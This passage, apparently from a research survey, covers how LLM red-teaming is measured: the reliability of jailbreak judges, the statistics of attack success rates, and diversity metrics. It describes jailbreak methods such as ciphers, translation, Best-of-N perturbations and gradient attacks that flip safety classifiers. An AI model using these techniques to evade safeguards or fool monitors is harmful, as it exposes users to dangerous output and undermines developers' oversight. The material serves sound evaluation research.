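Pairwise comparison, which Rainbow Teaming uses, can guide a search but can't produce an attack success rate (ASR) without a second judge. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that attacks on the judge worked on comparisons as well as on single scores. A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. In *ADVERSA* (2026), the judges independently score each reply on a five-point scale, and the system records how much their scores differ.

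### Building a judge when nobody has defined failure

All of these judges need a definition of failure before testing starts. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, argue that red-teaming adds little if a good classifier for the failure already exists, because the developer could use it to filter the training data or the model's replies. They therefore started with only a vague concern that GPT-3 makes false statements, and built the judge from the target's output.

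In the "explore" step, the researchers asked GPT-3 for interesting facts, grouped its statements by meaning and sampled from every group. In the "establish" step, two people labelled each of 20,000 statements. The researchers had planned to use only "true" and "false", but they added "neither" because many statements were opinions or too vague or obscure to classify. The two people gave the same label 60.5% of the time and directly contradicted each other 11.7% of the time. The researchers trained five classifiers on these labels and used them together as the judge. In the "exploit" step, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against that judge, with a reward for varied prompts.

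The judge classified 30% of GPT-3's original statements and 74% of its replies to the trained attacker as false. Many of these replies concerned US politics and resembled misinformation. However, the 74% figure comes from a weak judge, which recognised only 44% of the false statements in a held-out set.

The more convincing result comes from a comparison in which Casper and colleagues trained another attacker against a judge built from an existing dataset of true and false claims, with no "neither" label. That judge classified 95% of the replies as false, but the replies showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Most were toxic or violent text that made no factual claim. The same thing happened when ChatGPT supplied the labels instead of people. A judge with only two labels has to give a meaningless reply one of them, and the attacker learned to produce replies that received the rewarded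 label.

### Replies that get past a refusal but don't help

Souly and colleagues began their work after failing to reproduce an earlier study's 43% ASR against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they repeated the attack, the full replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 requests and three models, and most scored far below the figures in the papers that introduced them. The models were still easy to break, since an attacker who tried every jailbreak and kept the best reply to each request would have averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three.

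"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing to answer harmful requests. The jailbreaks were applied to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers such requests anyway. Those that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. Applying the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions also lowered GPT-4o's scores.

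Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss without needing anyone to judge harmful text. They made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and marked the answers. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the restriction} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy without the restriction}}.$$

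"The Jailbreak Tax" measured what share of its accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, counting only replies in which the jailbreak had overcome the refusal. On mathematics, the loss was as high as 92% for attacks that rewrite the request, but close to zero for an attack that fills the prompt with example dialogues.

More capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks used ciphers, which the weaker model often couldn't decode. The loss may still be large for complex work, since a preliminary test on a longer agent task found a loss of 40% even for a version of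 Opus 4.6. But when a strong model is asked a simple question, a jailbroken reply is now usually about as good as an ordinary one, so the two definitions of failure will mostly give the same result.

### Grading severity instead of answering yes or no

A verdict of 1 can stand for a rude joke or for a working cyberattack. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

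| Axis | What the assessor estimates |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill a working attack needs, once the technique is known |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could find the technique |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for example if no fix is available soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.

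Capability gain also depends on the date. In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time, but today it would get level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A yes-or-no judge would count the reply as the same failure at either date.

The scale grades a technique, so it can't replace the judge in a loop that produces thousands of replies. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, describes a scheme that suits such a loop better. Each conversation gets two scores, one for what the user asked for and one for how much closer the replies brought the user to causing harm. Graders score the request before they read the reply, because a harmless reply makes the request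 look innocent. The same working scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if they named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure.

### Why most flags can be wrong when failures are rare

Suppose a target fails in 2% of its replies. The judge catches 90% of the failures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 97% of the safe replies (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 3% of them. For 10,000 replies, the expected results are:

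| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe replies | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| All replies | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The judge's flags give an ASR of 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and only 180 of the 474 flags (38%) are correct, even though the judge's overall accuracy is nearly 97%. Safe replies outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

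The same arithmetic, run backwards, corrects the reported rate. Let $\theta$ be the true failure rate, $p$ the reported rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. Then

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

With the numbers above, $\theta = (0.0474 + 0.97 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 - 1) = 0.0174/0.87 = 2\%$. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in $s$ and $c$.

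That uncertainty matters most when failures are rare. If the tester assumes the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe replies instead of 3%, the corrected failure rate becomes 3.1%. Assuming 4% gives a corrected rate of 0.9%, and assuming 5% gives a negative one. Testing the judge on 200 safe replies wouldn't show which assumption is right, because the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.2 points would take about 7,300 human-labelled safe replies.

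The formula also fails when $s + c$ is close to 1. The judge then flags safe replies at about the same rate as failures, so its verdicts carry almost no information. The formula also divides by a number near zero, which magnifies any error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that testers can reuse measured error rates on another model only if they assume the judge behaves the same way on both.

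A reported rate of zero is no easier to correct. With a judge that never flags a safe reply, the formula reduces to $\theta = p/s$, which is zero for any nonzero sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-service agents that handle transactions, describes a batch of conversations in which the judge reported no failures. It concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human labels, since the judge may be unable to detect the kind of failure that occurred.

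### What an attacker learns from a faulty judge

The judge's errors, treated as constant so far, increase when an attacker is trained on the judge's verdicts, because a wrongly flagged reply earns the same reward as a real failure. If the tester in the example trained the attacker on all 474 flagged prompts, 62% of the training data would be prompts whose replies the judge had wrongly flagged.

A judge for the peanut rule might flag any reply containing the word "peanut". Asking the assistant to confirm that a dish contains no peanuts would then be a much easier way to get a flagged reply than getting it to recommend peanuts. The attacker would soon ask almost nothing else, and its ASR would approach 100% without a single real failure. Casper and colleagues' second attacker exploited its judge in a similar way with toxic nonsense, and Hong and colleagues' curiosity-trained attacker elicited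 polite replies that its judge classified as toxic.

Choosing among many replies, without any training, has a similar effect. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag among 100 safe replies is $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or about 95%. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each and counted a request as broken if the chosen reply passed the judge. The ASR per request was 100% with phrase matching, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a rubric grader. They estimated about 42% from an informal reading. The model did answer some of the requests when asked often enough, but phrase matching and the trained classifier gave rates roughly double that estimate.

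Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) examined this with human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. One of the attacks they tested, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that the judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of all the attacks before they corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. They also followed several attacks as they were optimised and found that people did not consistently rate the later replies as more harmful.

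### Changes of style, target and attack

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 HarmBench replies that three people had labelled. Gao then took the harmful replies that each judge had correctly flagged and added harmless text around them, such as a polite introduction or an opening sentence of refusal. The harmful content stayed word for word the same. The share of replies flagged follows from the precision and recall figures:

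| Judge | Replies flagged | Precision | Recall | Correct flags reversed by added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 45% | | | |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 83.5% | 97.4% | 3.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with instructions | 36% | 81.0% | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with instructions | 8% | 94.0% | 17.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B with instructions | 3% | 88.9% | 5.9% | 100% |

The same replies would therefore give an ASR of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the results are weak evidence about how a frontier model with a careful rubric would perform. Still, surface features strongly affected the three models' judgments. The refusal sentence alone reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct flags. It also misled a human annotator twice in an audit of 80 replies.

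The HarmBench classifier resisted added text but not a gradient attack. Gao, who had access to the classifier's weights, used this attack to find short strings of characters that reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. These attacks hide real failures, so they would make a target model look safer than it is.

Schwinn and colleagues tested judges on unfamiliar attacks and targets. They collected replies from four open models under five kinds of attack and had people label 6,642 of them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four published judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, averaged about 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On such a subset, $s + c - 1$ equals twice the accuracy minus 1, here 0.14, so the correction formula would multiply any error in the reported rate by about seven.

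The 57% figure covers only replies that another judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so it doesn't measure how often judges are right in ordinary use. This selection left out the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of a normal run. The study does show that judges are poor at separating real failures from false alarms among the flagged replies, which are the ones a red-teaming dataset keeps. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages printed beside its two counts.

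Accuracy also varied with the combination of attack and target. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unaltered requests and on 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. High average agreement can hide such differences. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Llama Guard 3 agreed well with people overall, but it put the ASR of one control condition at 32.3%, far above what people found. The target there was RWKV, a language model with an unusual architecture.

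### Separate judges, audits and panels

The most common safeguard is to use one judge to guide the attacker and another to measure the result. Mazeika and colleagues provide a second classifier for this purpose, built on a different model and trained on half as much data, and forbid developers to optimise against the main one. On about 600 human-labelled replies, the second classifier made 51 errors and the main one 41. They shared 26 of these, about half of the second classifier's total, whereas independent errors would have coincided only three or four times. The researchers consider the two classifiers distinct enough despite this overlap. A separate judge removes some of the inflation, and would probably remove more if it worked differently from the main one.

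Auditing a random sample of the flags is more dependable. Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In the worked example, that gives 4.7% × 0.38 = 1.8%, close to the true 2%. Labelling 200 of the 474 flags would measure precision to within about seven percentage points, with a small fraction of the work needed to measure specificity precisely.

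The precision must be measured on the same campaign, however. The HarmBench classifier's 83.5% precision was measured on a set in which 45% of the replies were harmful, and its figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the safe ones. With the same error rates on a target that fails 2% of the time, it would report an ASR of about 18%, and only 11% of its flags would be right. Multiplying that ASR by 83.5% would still give nearly 15%. The classifier would probably flag plain refusals less often than it flagged the safe replies in that set, but only an audit can show how much less often.

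Auditing only the flagged replies doesn't reveal missed failures. The judge in the example passed 9,526 replies, 20 of which were failures, so a random sample of 500 passed replies would contain about one failure. Testers who worry about missed failures have to label many more replies, or insert known failures and count how many the judge catches.

Panels of judges work to the extent that their members make different mistakes. If a tester counted only replies that two judges both flagged, and each judge had the error rates in the example, 95% of the flags would be right if the judges erred independently. If they shared half their errors, as the two HarmBench classifiers roughly do, about 54% would be. Schwinn and colleagues found that averaging several judges' scores did not clearly align them with human ratings, and that on some requests nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong. Three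 of their judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that every other judge had misjudged.

Schwinn and colleagues got better results by collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 38%, five flags would include at least one real failure 91% of the time if the errors were independent. The real figure is lower, because a judge that misjudges one reply to a request will often misjudge the next in the same way. A person still has to read the replies to find out which requests produced a real failure.

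## How are success and variety counted?

Even with a perfect judge, the same replies can give very different success rates. Suppose a tester has 100 requests for peanut recipes. The attacker writes 30 prompts for each, and the cooking assistant answers every prompt once. Of the 3,000 replies, 60 are failures, spread over 20 of the requests. The tester then sends the 60 successful prompts five more times each. The results might look like this:

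| What the tester counts | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60 of 3,000 | 2% |
| Requests broken within 30 attempts | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| New replies to the 60 successful prompts | 90 of 300 | 30% |
| Successful prompts that work at least once more in five tries | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| New replies to the six prompts that worked five times out of five | 30 of 30 | 100% |

All five are attack success rates for the same assistant. The 2% describes how the assistant responds to this attacker, and the 20% is the share of the recipes a persistent person could get. The last three rows cover only the prompts that the tester kept, as does the ASR of Diao and colleagues' Hard set. Hu and colleagues use the strictest of these filters, keeping a prompt only if all five replies from a surrogate model are harmful.

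Published reports sometimes leave unclear what unit they are counting, such as prompts or replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes an example from Anthropic's safety report on Claude 2. Four of 328 harmful prompts drew a reply that was more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. But the testers had sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not publish how many of those were harmful. If one harmful reply was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per reply could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

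The word "attempt" can have two meanings in one table. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) calculates success rates by dividing confirmed jailbreaks by attempts. A tree search, in which the attacker tries and refines many prompts for one request, counts as one attempt. When the attacker instead applies six fixed disguises, such as ciphers, to a request, each disguise counts as a separate attempt. Against Claude Opus 4.8, the tree search succeeded in 8.52% of attempts and the disguises in 0.17%, a fiftyfold difference. Per request, the difference could be as small as eightfold, because the 80 successful attempts with disguises might each have involved a different request.

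The denominator may also exclude attempts that got no answer. Franco's tree search succeeded less often against Claude Fable 5 (5.02%) than against Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that each model answered, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 10.1% respectively. The rate over all attempts measures what an attacker can obtain, while excluding unanswered prompts gives a measure of how safe the model is when it replies.

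### Why an average rate cannot be extrapolated

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a request succeeds. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 30$, this is 26%. It is tempting to apply the formula to an average ASR, but that works only if every request is equally vulnerable. Here are three sets of requests with the same average:

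| Set of requests | 1 attempt | 30 attempts | 300 attempts | Chance that a successful prompt works again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1% | 26% | 95% | 1% |
| One in ten works 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 9.6% | 10% | 10% |
| One in a hundred always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

With an average success rate of 1% per attempt, anywhere from 1% to 26% of requests could succeed at least once in 30 attempts. Retrying prompts that have worked once could distinguish these cases with little computation, as the last column suggests. If the probability of success $p$ depends only on the request, a prompt that has worked once will work again with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$, which is higher when a few requests account for most of the successes.

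A tester who stores the result of every attempt doesn't have to estimate $p$ at all. If $c$ of $M$ stored attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains a success is

$$1-\binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}.$$

If two of 100 attempts succeed and $k = 30$, the chance that 30 attempts drawn from the 100 include at least one success is 51%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this figure predicts an attacker's success only if the attempts differ. If the prompt never changes and the target always gives its most probable reply, all 30 attempts produce the same reply. The paper recommends checking the ratio of distinct replies to attempts for each request.

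### How success grows with more attempts

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how an attack's success rate rises with the number of attempts. The Best-of-N attack sends up to thousands of randomly altered versions of a request, with changes such as random capitals and scrambled letters. The researchers ran it on 159 HarmBench requests and checked the flagged replies by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without alterations. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

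Some requests are evidently far harder to break than others, since 22% were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts. If all the requests were equally vulnerable, breaking 41% of them in 100 attempts would mean a success rate of about 0.5% per attempt, and 1,000 attempts would break more than 99% of them.

Hughes and colleagues described the growth with a power law,

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b},$$

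in which $N$ is the number of attempts per request. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that $b$ is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in $N$ divides the left-hand side by about 1.9. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the ASR at 10,000, they were off by 4.4 percentage points on average for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

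*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. Averaging over prompts with unequal success rates produces curves that closely resemble one. Other researchers had reported a later switch to exponential growth, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the datasets. This is plausible because any finite list has a most resistant request, and after enough attempts the remaining gap to full success shrinks at that request's rate. The fitted curve may therefore reflect these 159 requests as much as the model, which is a reason to distrust forecasts far beyond the data.

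The successful prompts were also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, text prompts worked 30% of the time on average, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. Luck explains only part of the original success, because on the strongest text models from three developers, sending 500 altered versions of each request worked on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sending the original version 500 times.

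A company with a deployed product faces a slightly different problem, since its users send many different prompts, most of them once. If prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure among $n$ prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If a thousand prompts each have an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%. In practice the chances vary widely, and the overall chance depends mostly on the few prompts most likely to work, which a small test will probably miss.

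In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous those missing prompts will be. They measure $p_i$ for every test prompt, including those that never caused a failure in ordinary testing, and convert each $p_i$ to a score $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the score that only one prompt in $n$ would exceed.

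Jones and colleagues tested 100 to 1,000 prompts and used the results to forecast the highest $p_i$, the probability that prompt $i$ produces the harmful output, among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but much lower than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. They correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts in 75% of cases.

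Both methods assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. That assumption fails when an attacker learns from each refusal, and neither study tested its forecasts against such an attacker.

### Three measures of variety

Self-BLEU measures variety in wording. For each prompt, it calculates how many of the short word sequences also occur in the other prompts, then averages the results. As *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) explains, identical texts score 1 and completely different ones score 0, so a low score means high variety. Take three prompts for the cooking assistant:

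1. Suggest a stew with groundnuts
2. Suggest a soup with groundnuts
3. Which groundnut casserole would you recommend?

This example counts only pairs of neighbouring words, while the real measure combines sequences of several lengths. Prompts 1 and 2 share two of their four pairs, so each scores 0.5. Prompt 3 shares none and scores 0, for an average of 0.33. If the attacker replaces prompt 2 with "Name some thick groundnut dish", the average falls to 0, the best possible score, even though all three prompts still ask for much the same dish and exploit the same weakness.

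Self-BLEU also tends to rise with the number of prompts, because each prompt can match more text. An attacker that finds more successes can therefore look more repetitive. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) deals with this by drawing 100 random subsets of the same size from each collection and averaging their Self-BLEU scores.

Mean embedding distance measures variety in meaning. The distance between two prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embedding vectors. If the stew and casserole prompts are 0.1 apart and a prompt about peanut brittle is 0.6 from both, the mean over the three pairs is $(0.1+0.6+0.6)/3 = 0.43$. This measure detects paraphrases that Self-BLEU misses.

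But an average can hide repetition, as it does in Hong and colleagues' novelty reward. Suppose one dataset contains two unrelated prompts, each copied 50 times, and another contains 100 different prompts, all 0.5 apart. The mean distance is 0.505 for the copies and 0.5 for the different prompts, so the copies look slightly more varied. The Vendi Score, which Zhao and colleagues reported alongside the other two measures, is 2 for the copies and about 19 for the different prompts. It measures the effective number of different prompts by taking the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues, after scaling them to sum to 1.

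Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures of variety on collections whose variety they controlled by changing the number of topics, how evenly the texts were spread over them, or how much the topics differed. Mean pairwise distance is the most common measure in language research, but several alternatives beat it on all three tests. Graph entropy did best overall. The texts were about Wikipedia topics, so the ranking may differ for adversarial prompts.

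Even a good embedding measure doesn't help if it measures the wrong kind of variety. If the attacker sets every request in a play, once for satay, once for brownies and once for breakfast cereal, the prompts are far apart in meaning but rely on one technique. Wang and colleagues object to using embedding distance as a training reward because it may not produce variety in attack style or type of harm.

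Comparing only prompts written for the same request removes the effect of topic. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) did this for a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained together with a small target. In three training runs, the prompts for each request ended up 61% to 63% as far apart as before training. Over the same runs, the ASR of the first prompt for each request rose by 58 to 81 percentage points against the original target.

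Counting clusters gives the most readable result, a number of groups, but the tester has to decide how close two prompts must be to belong together. Suppose prompts about stew, soup, satay and brittle lie on a line in that order, with gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Joining neighbours less than 0.15 apart gives three groups, while a limit of 0.25 gives two and a limit of 0.35 gives one.

The number of topic clusters also depends on the number of successes. Zymet and colleagues found 14 clusters in one run against Llama 3 70B and 24 in a more aggressive run with more successes. The 24 clusters were narrower and covered about the same harm categories but concentrated more on health. When they grouped the first run by technique, they found nine families. They required at least 15 prompts per cluster, so they would not have counted a rare kind of failure.

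A cluster count ignores balance as well. If 91 of 100 successes fall in one group and nine other groups have one each, the count is ten, the same as for an even spread. The Gini–Simpson index, which is the probability that two randomly drawn successes belong to different groups, is

$$1-\sum_j q_j^2,$$

where $q_j$ is the share of successes in group $j$. It is 0.17 for the lopsided set and 0.9 for the even one. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, applies the index separately to the consequence of an attack, the method of injection and the place where the attacker hid the instruction. A success on one of these axes can't conceal repetition on another.

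### Related prompts and confidence intervals

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that with 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate (ASR) runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They list jailbreak studies with as few as 40 or 50 requests, where the interval is wider.

This calculation assumes independent trials, which prompts from one seed are not. If a seed exploits a real weakness, many of its rewrites will work, and if it doesn't, most will fail. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. With $m$ prompts per seed and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for one seed, $n$ prompts carry about as much information as

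$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A thousand prompts from 40 seeds, with 25 prompts each and $\rho = 0.1$, are worth about 294. For an ASR of 8%, the interval widens from 6.3–9.7% to 4.9–11.1%.

Resampling whole seeds avoids the need to estimate $\rho$. The tester draws 40 seeds at random with replacement, takes all the prompts belonging to each, computes the ASR and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Tava used the same procedure for variety, resampling 26 requests with all eight prompts for each. At one check, a training run had kept 67% of its original variety, but the upper end of the interval was 75.4%. The run did not meet the study's criterion for a loss of variety, which required the whole interval to be below 75%.

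Such an interval accounts only for variation from the choice of requests, and retraining the attacker can change the result much more. Tava's three runs used the same settings with different random seeds, and each produced 36,864 training prompts. Their success rates against the target during training were 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. For each rate, an interval that treated the prompts as independent would extend less than half a percentage point either way. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial when the attacker learns as it goes, however many prompts the campaign contains.

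### When two rates can be compared

Suppose one jailbreak has an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% and another has an ASR of 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that we can conclude the first is better only if two conditions hold. The underlying probabilities must be meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and the ASRs must measure them accurately (measurement validity). Nobody in medicine would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate, but they found that jailbreak researchers make comparisons of this kind quite often.

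A 2023 study reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings for sampling replies, and 31% for the gradient attack of Zou and colleagues. The study's method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the gradient attack had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models. The ASR per reply stayed near 20% under almost every setting, but the share of requests jailbroken at least once in 49 replies rose as sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the success rate of many prompts and raised that of others from almost zero to slightly above zero. These changes left the average about the same, but even a small chance of success per reply becomes much larger over 49 replies.

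They also sent 160 unaltered prompts from another study to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the judges were not identical. Still, a new attack that makes many attempts has to outperform simple repetition before its success can be attributed to its design.

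The prompts themselves may account for part of the 83%, since 31% of them worked on this model on the first try in the original study. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts about political activities and judged that only one would clearly violate the policy if answered. Several are only questions about whether the model can do something. The researchers also warn against concluding that a model is weaker on one type of harm than another, because nobody has made the prompts for each type equally difficult.

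A comparison between two models can still be unfair when the same judge scores both, if the judge makes different errors on each. Wan and colleagues found one case in which the choice of judge and threshold changed which model looked more robust.

Small technical choices can matter as much as the attack. Beyer and colleagues ran the gradient attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the conversation format, numerical precision and filter for unusable characters. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. A ten-point difference between two papers could therefore come entirely from such choices. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same number of allowed attempts or the same success rate.

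They accept that small studies are sometimes useful, since 50 requests can be enough to show a very large effect. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise criticize only red-teaming that produces rates for comparison, since one working prompt is enough to prove that a failure exists.

### What a report has to state

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on the safety of leading models and found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of trials. None described how the trials depended on one another. For the peanut test at the start of this section, an interpretable report would include:

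| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Requests | 100 peanut recipes, chosen before testing |
| Target | Model version, system message, filters and sampling settings |
| Attacker | Access to the target, any training on it, and 30 prompts per request with one reply each |
| Definition of failure | The reply contains a usable recipe with peanuts |
| Judge | Its name, threshold and error rates on this target |
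| Counts | 60 of 3,000 attempts and 20 of 100 requests |
| Selection | No prompts removed before counting |
| Uncertainty | 13% to 29% of requests, with the request as the unit |
| Variety | Successes in each group, and how the tester formed the groups |

Zero failures in 520 independent trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.57% at 95% confidence, and the limit is higher if the prompts are related. To interpret a result of zero, Kaur also asks how often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to be unsafe and on one that is acceptably safe. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, finding no failures cuts the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90% of both kinds, the result is no evidence either way.

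## What happens when success, variety and realism are optimised together?

An attacker that repeats its best prompt can get a high attack success rate (ASR) and still produce a nearly useless dataset. An attacker that must also write varied, realistic prompts usually succeeds less often. Jailbreak-Zero, the policy-based method that Hu and colleagues at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University published in January 2026, measures success, variety and realism and trains the attacker to improve all three.

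### From a policy to a set of prompts

The attacker is Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It gets the name and definition of one of Llama Guard's 14 policies, but no list of jailbreak techniques and no example attacks. For the cooking assistant, it would get only the rule against recommending peanuts, with no hint to try groundnuts or satay.

Jailbreak-Zero writes a large number of prompts at once and selects the best, whereas many other methods improve a prompt step by step. The attacker writes 20,000 prompts for each policy. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answers each prompt five times, and Llama Guard 3 judges every reply. A run over all 14 policies therefore takes 280,000 prompts and 1.4 million verdicts. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as successful only if the judge finds all five replies unsafe.

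If each reply to a prompt is a failure with probability $q$, independently of the others, the prompt passes this filter with probability $q^5$:

| Chance that one reply fails ($q$) | All five fail (kept) | Four fail | Three or fewer fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The filter removes two thirds of the prompts that work 80% of the time and nearly all of those that work half the time. The surviving prompts are reliable, which helps developers who want to reuse them, but the resulting ASR can't be compared with a rate per reply. If 21% of proposals score five out of five, the share of unsafe replies could be anywhere from 21% to 84%, depending on how often the other proposals drew unsafe replies.

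Requiring five verdicts also protects against random errors by the judge. If its errors were independent, even a judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in five would flag all five replies to a harmless prompt only 0.03% of the time, but Llama Guard's errors evidently aren't independent. Hu and colleagues had people review the replies to 140 prompts that had passed the filter, and the reviewers confirmed 118 (84.3%). For the other 22, Llama Guard had flagged all five replies, and no reviewer found any of those replies harmful. The judge seems to make the same mistake on every reply to certain prompts, and sampling more replies can't correct that.

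The 84.3% also comes from a lenient test, because one harmful reply out of five was enough to confirm a prompt. It means only that at least 118 of the 700 replies, or 17%, were harmful.

### Scores for coverage, diversity and fidelity

Coverage is the share of policies for which the attacker finds enough different successful prompts. With $P$ policies,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_p > 10\%\big],$$

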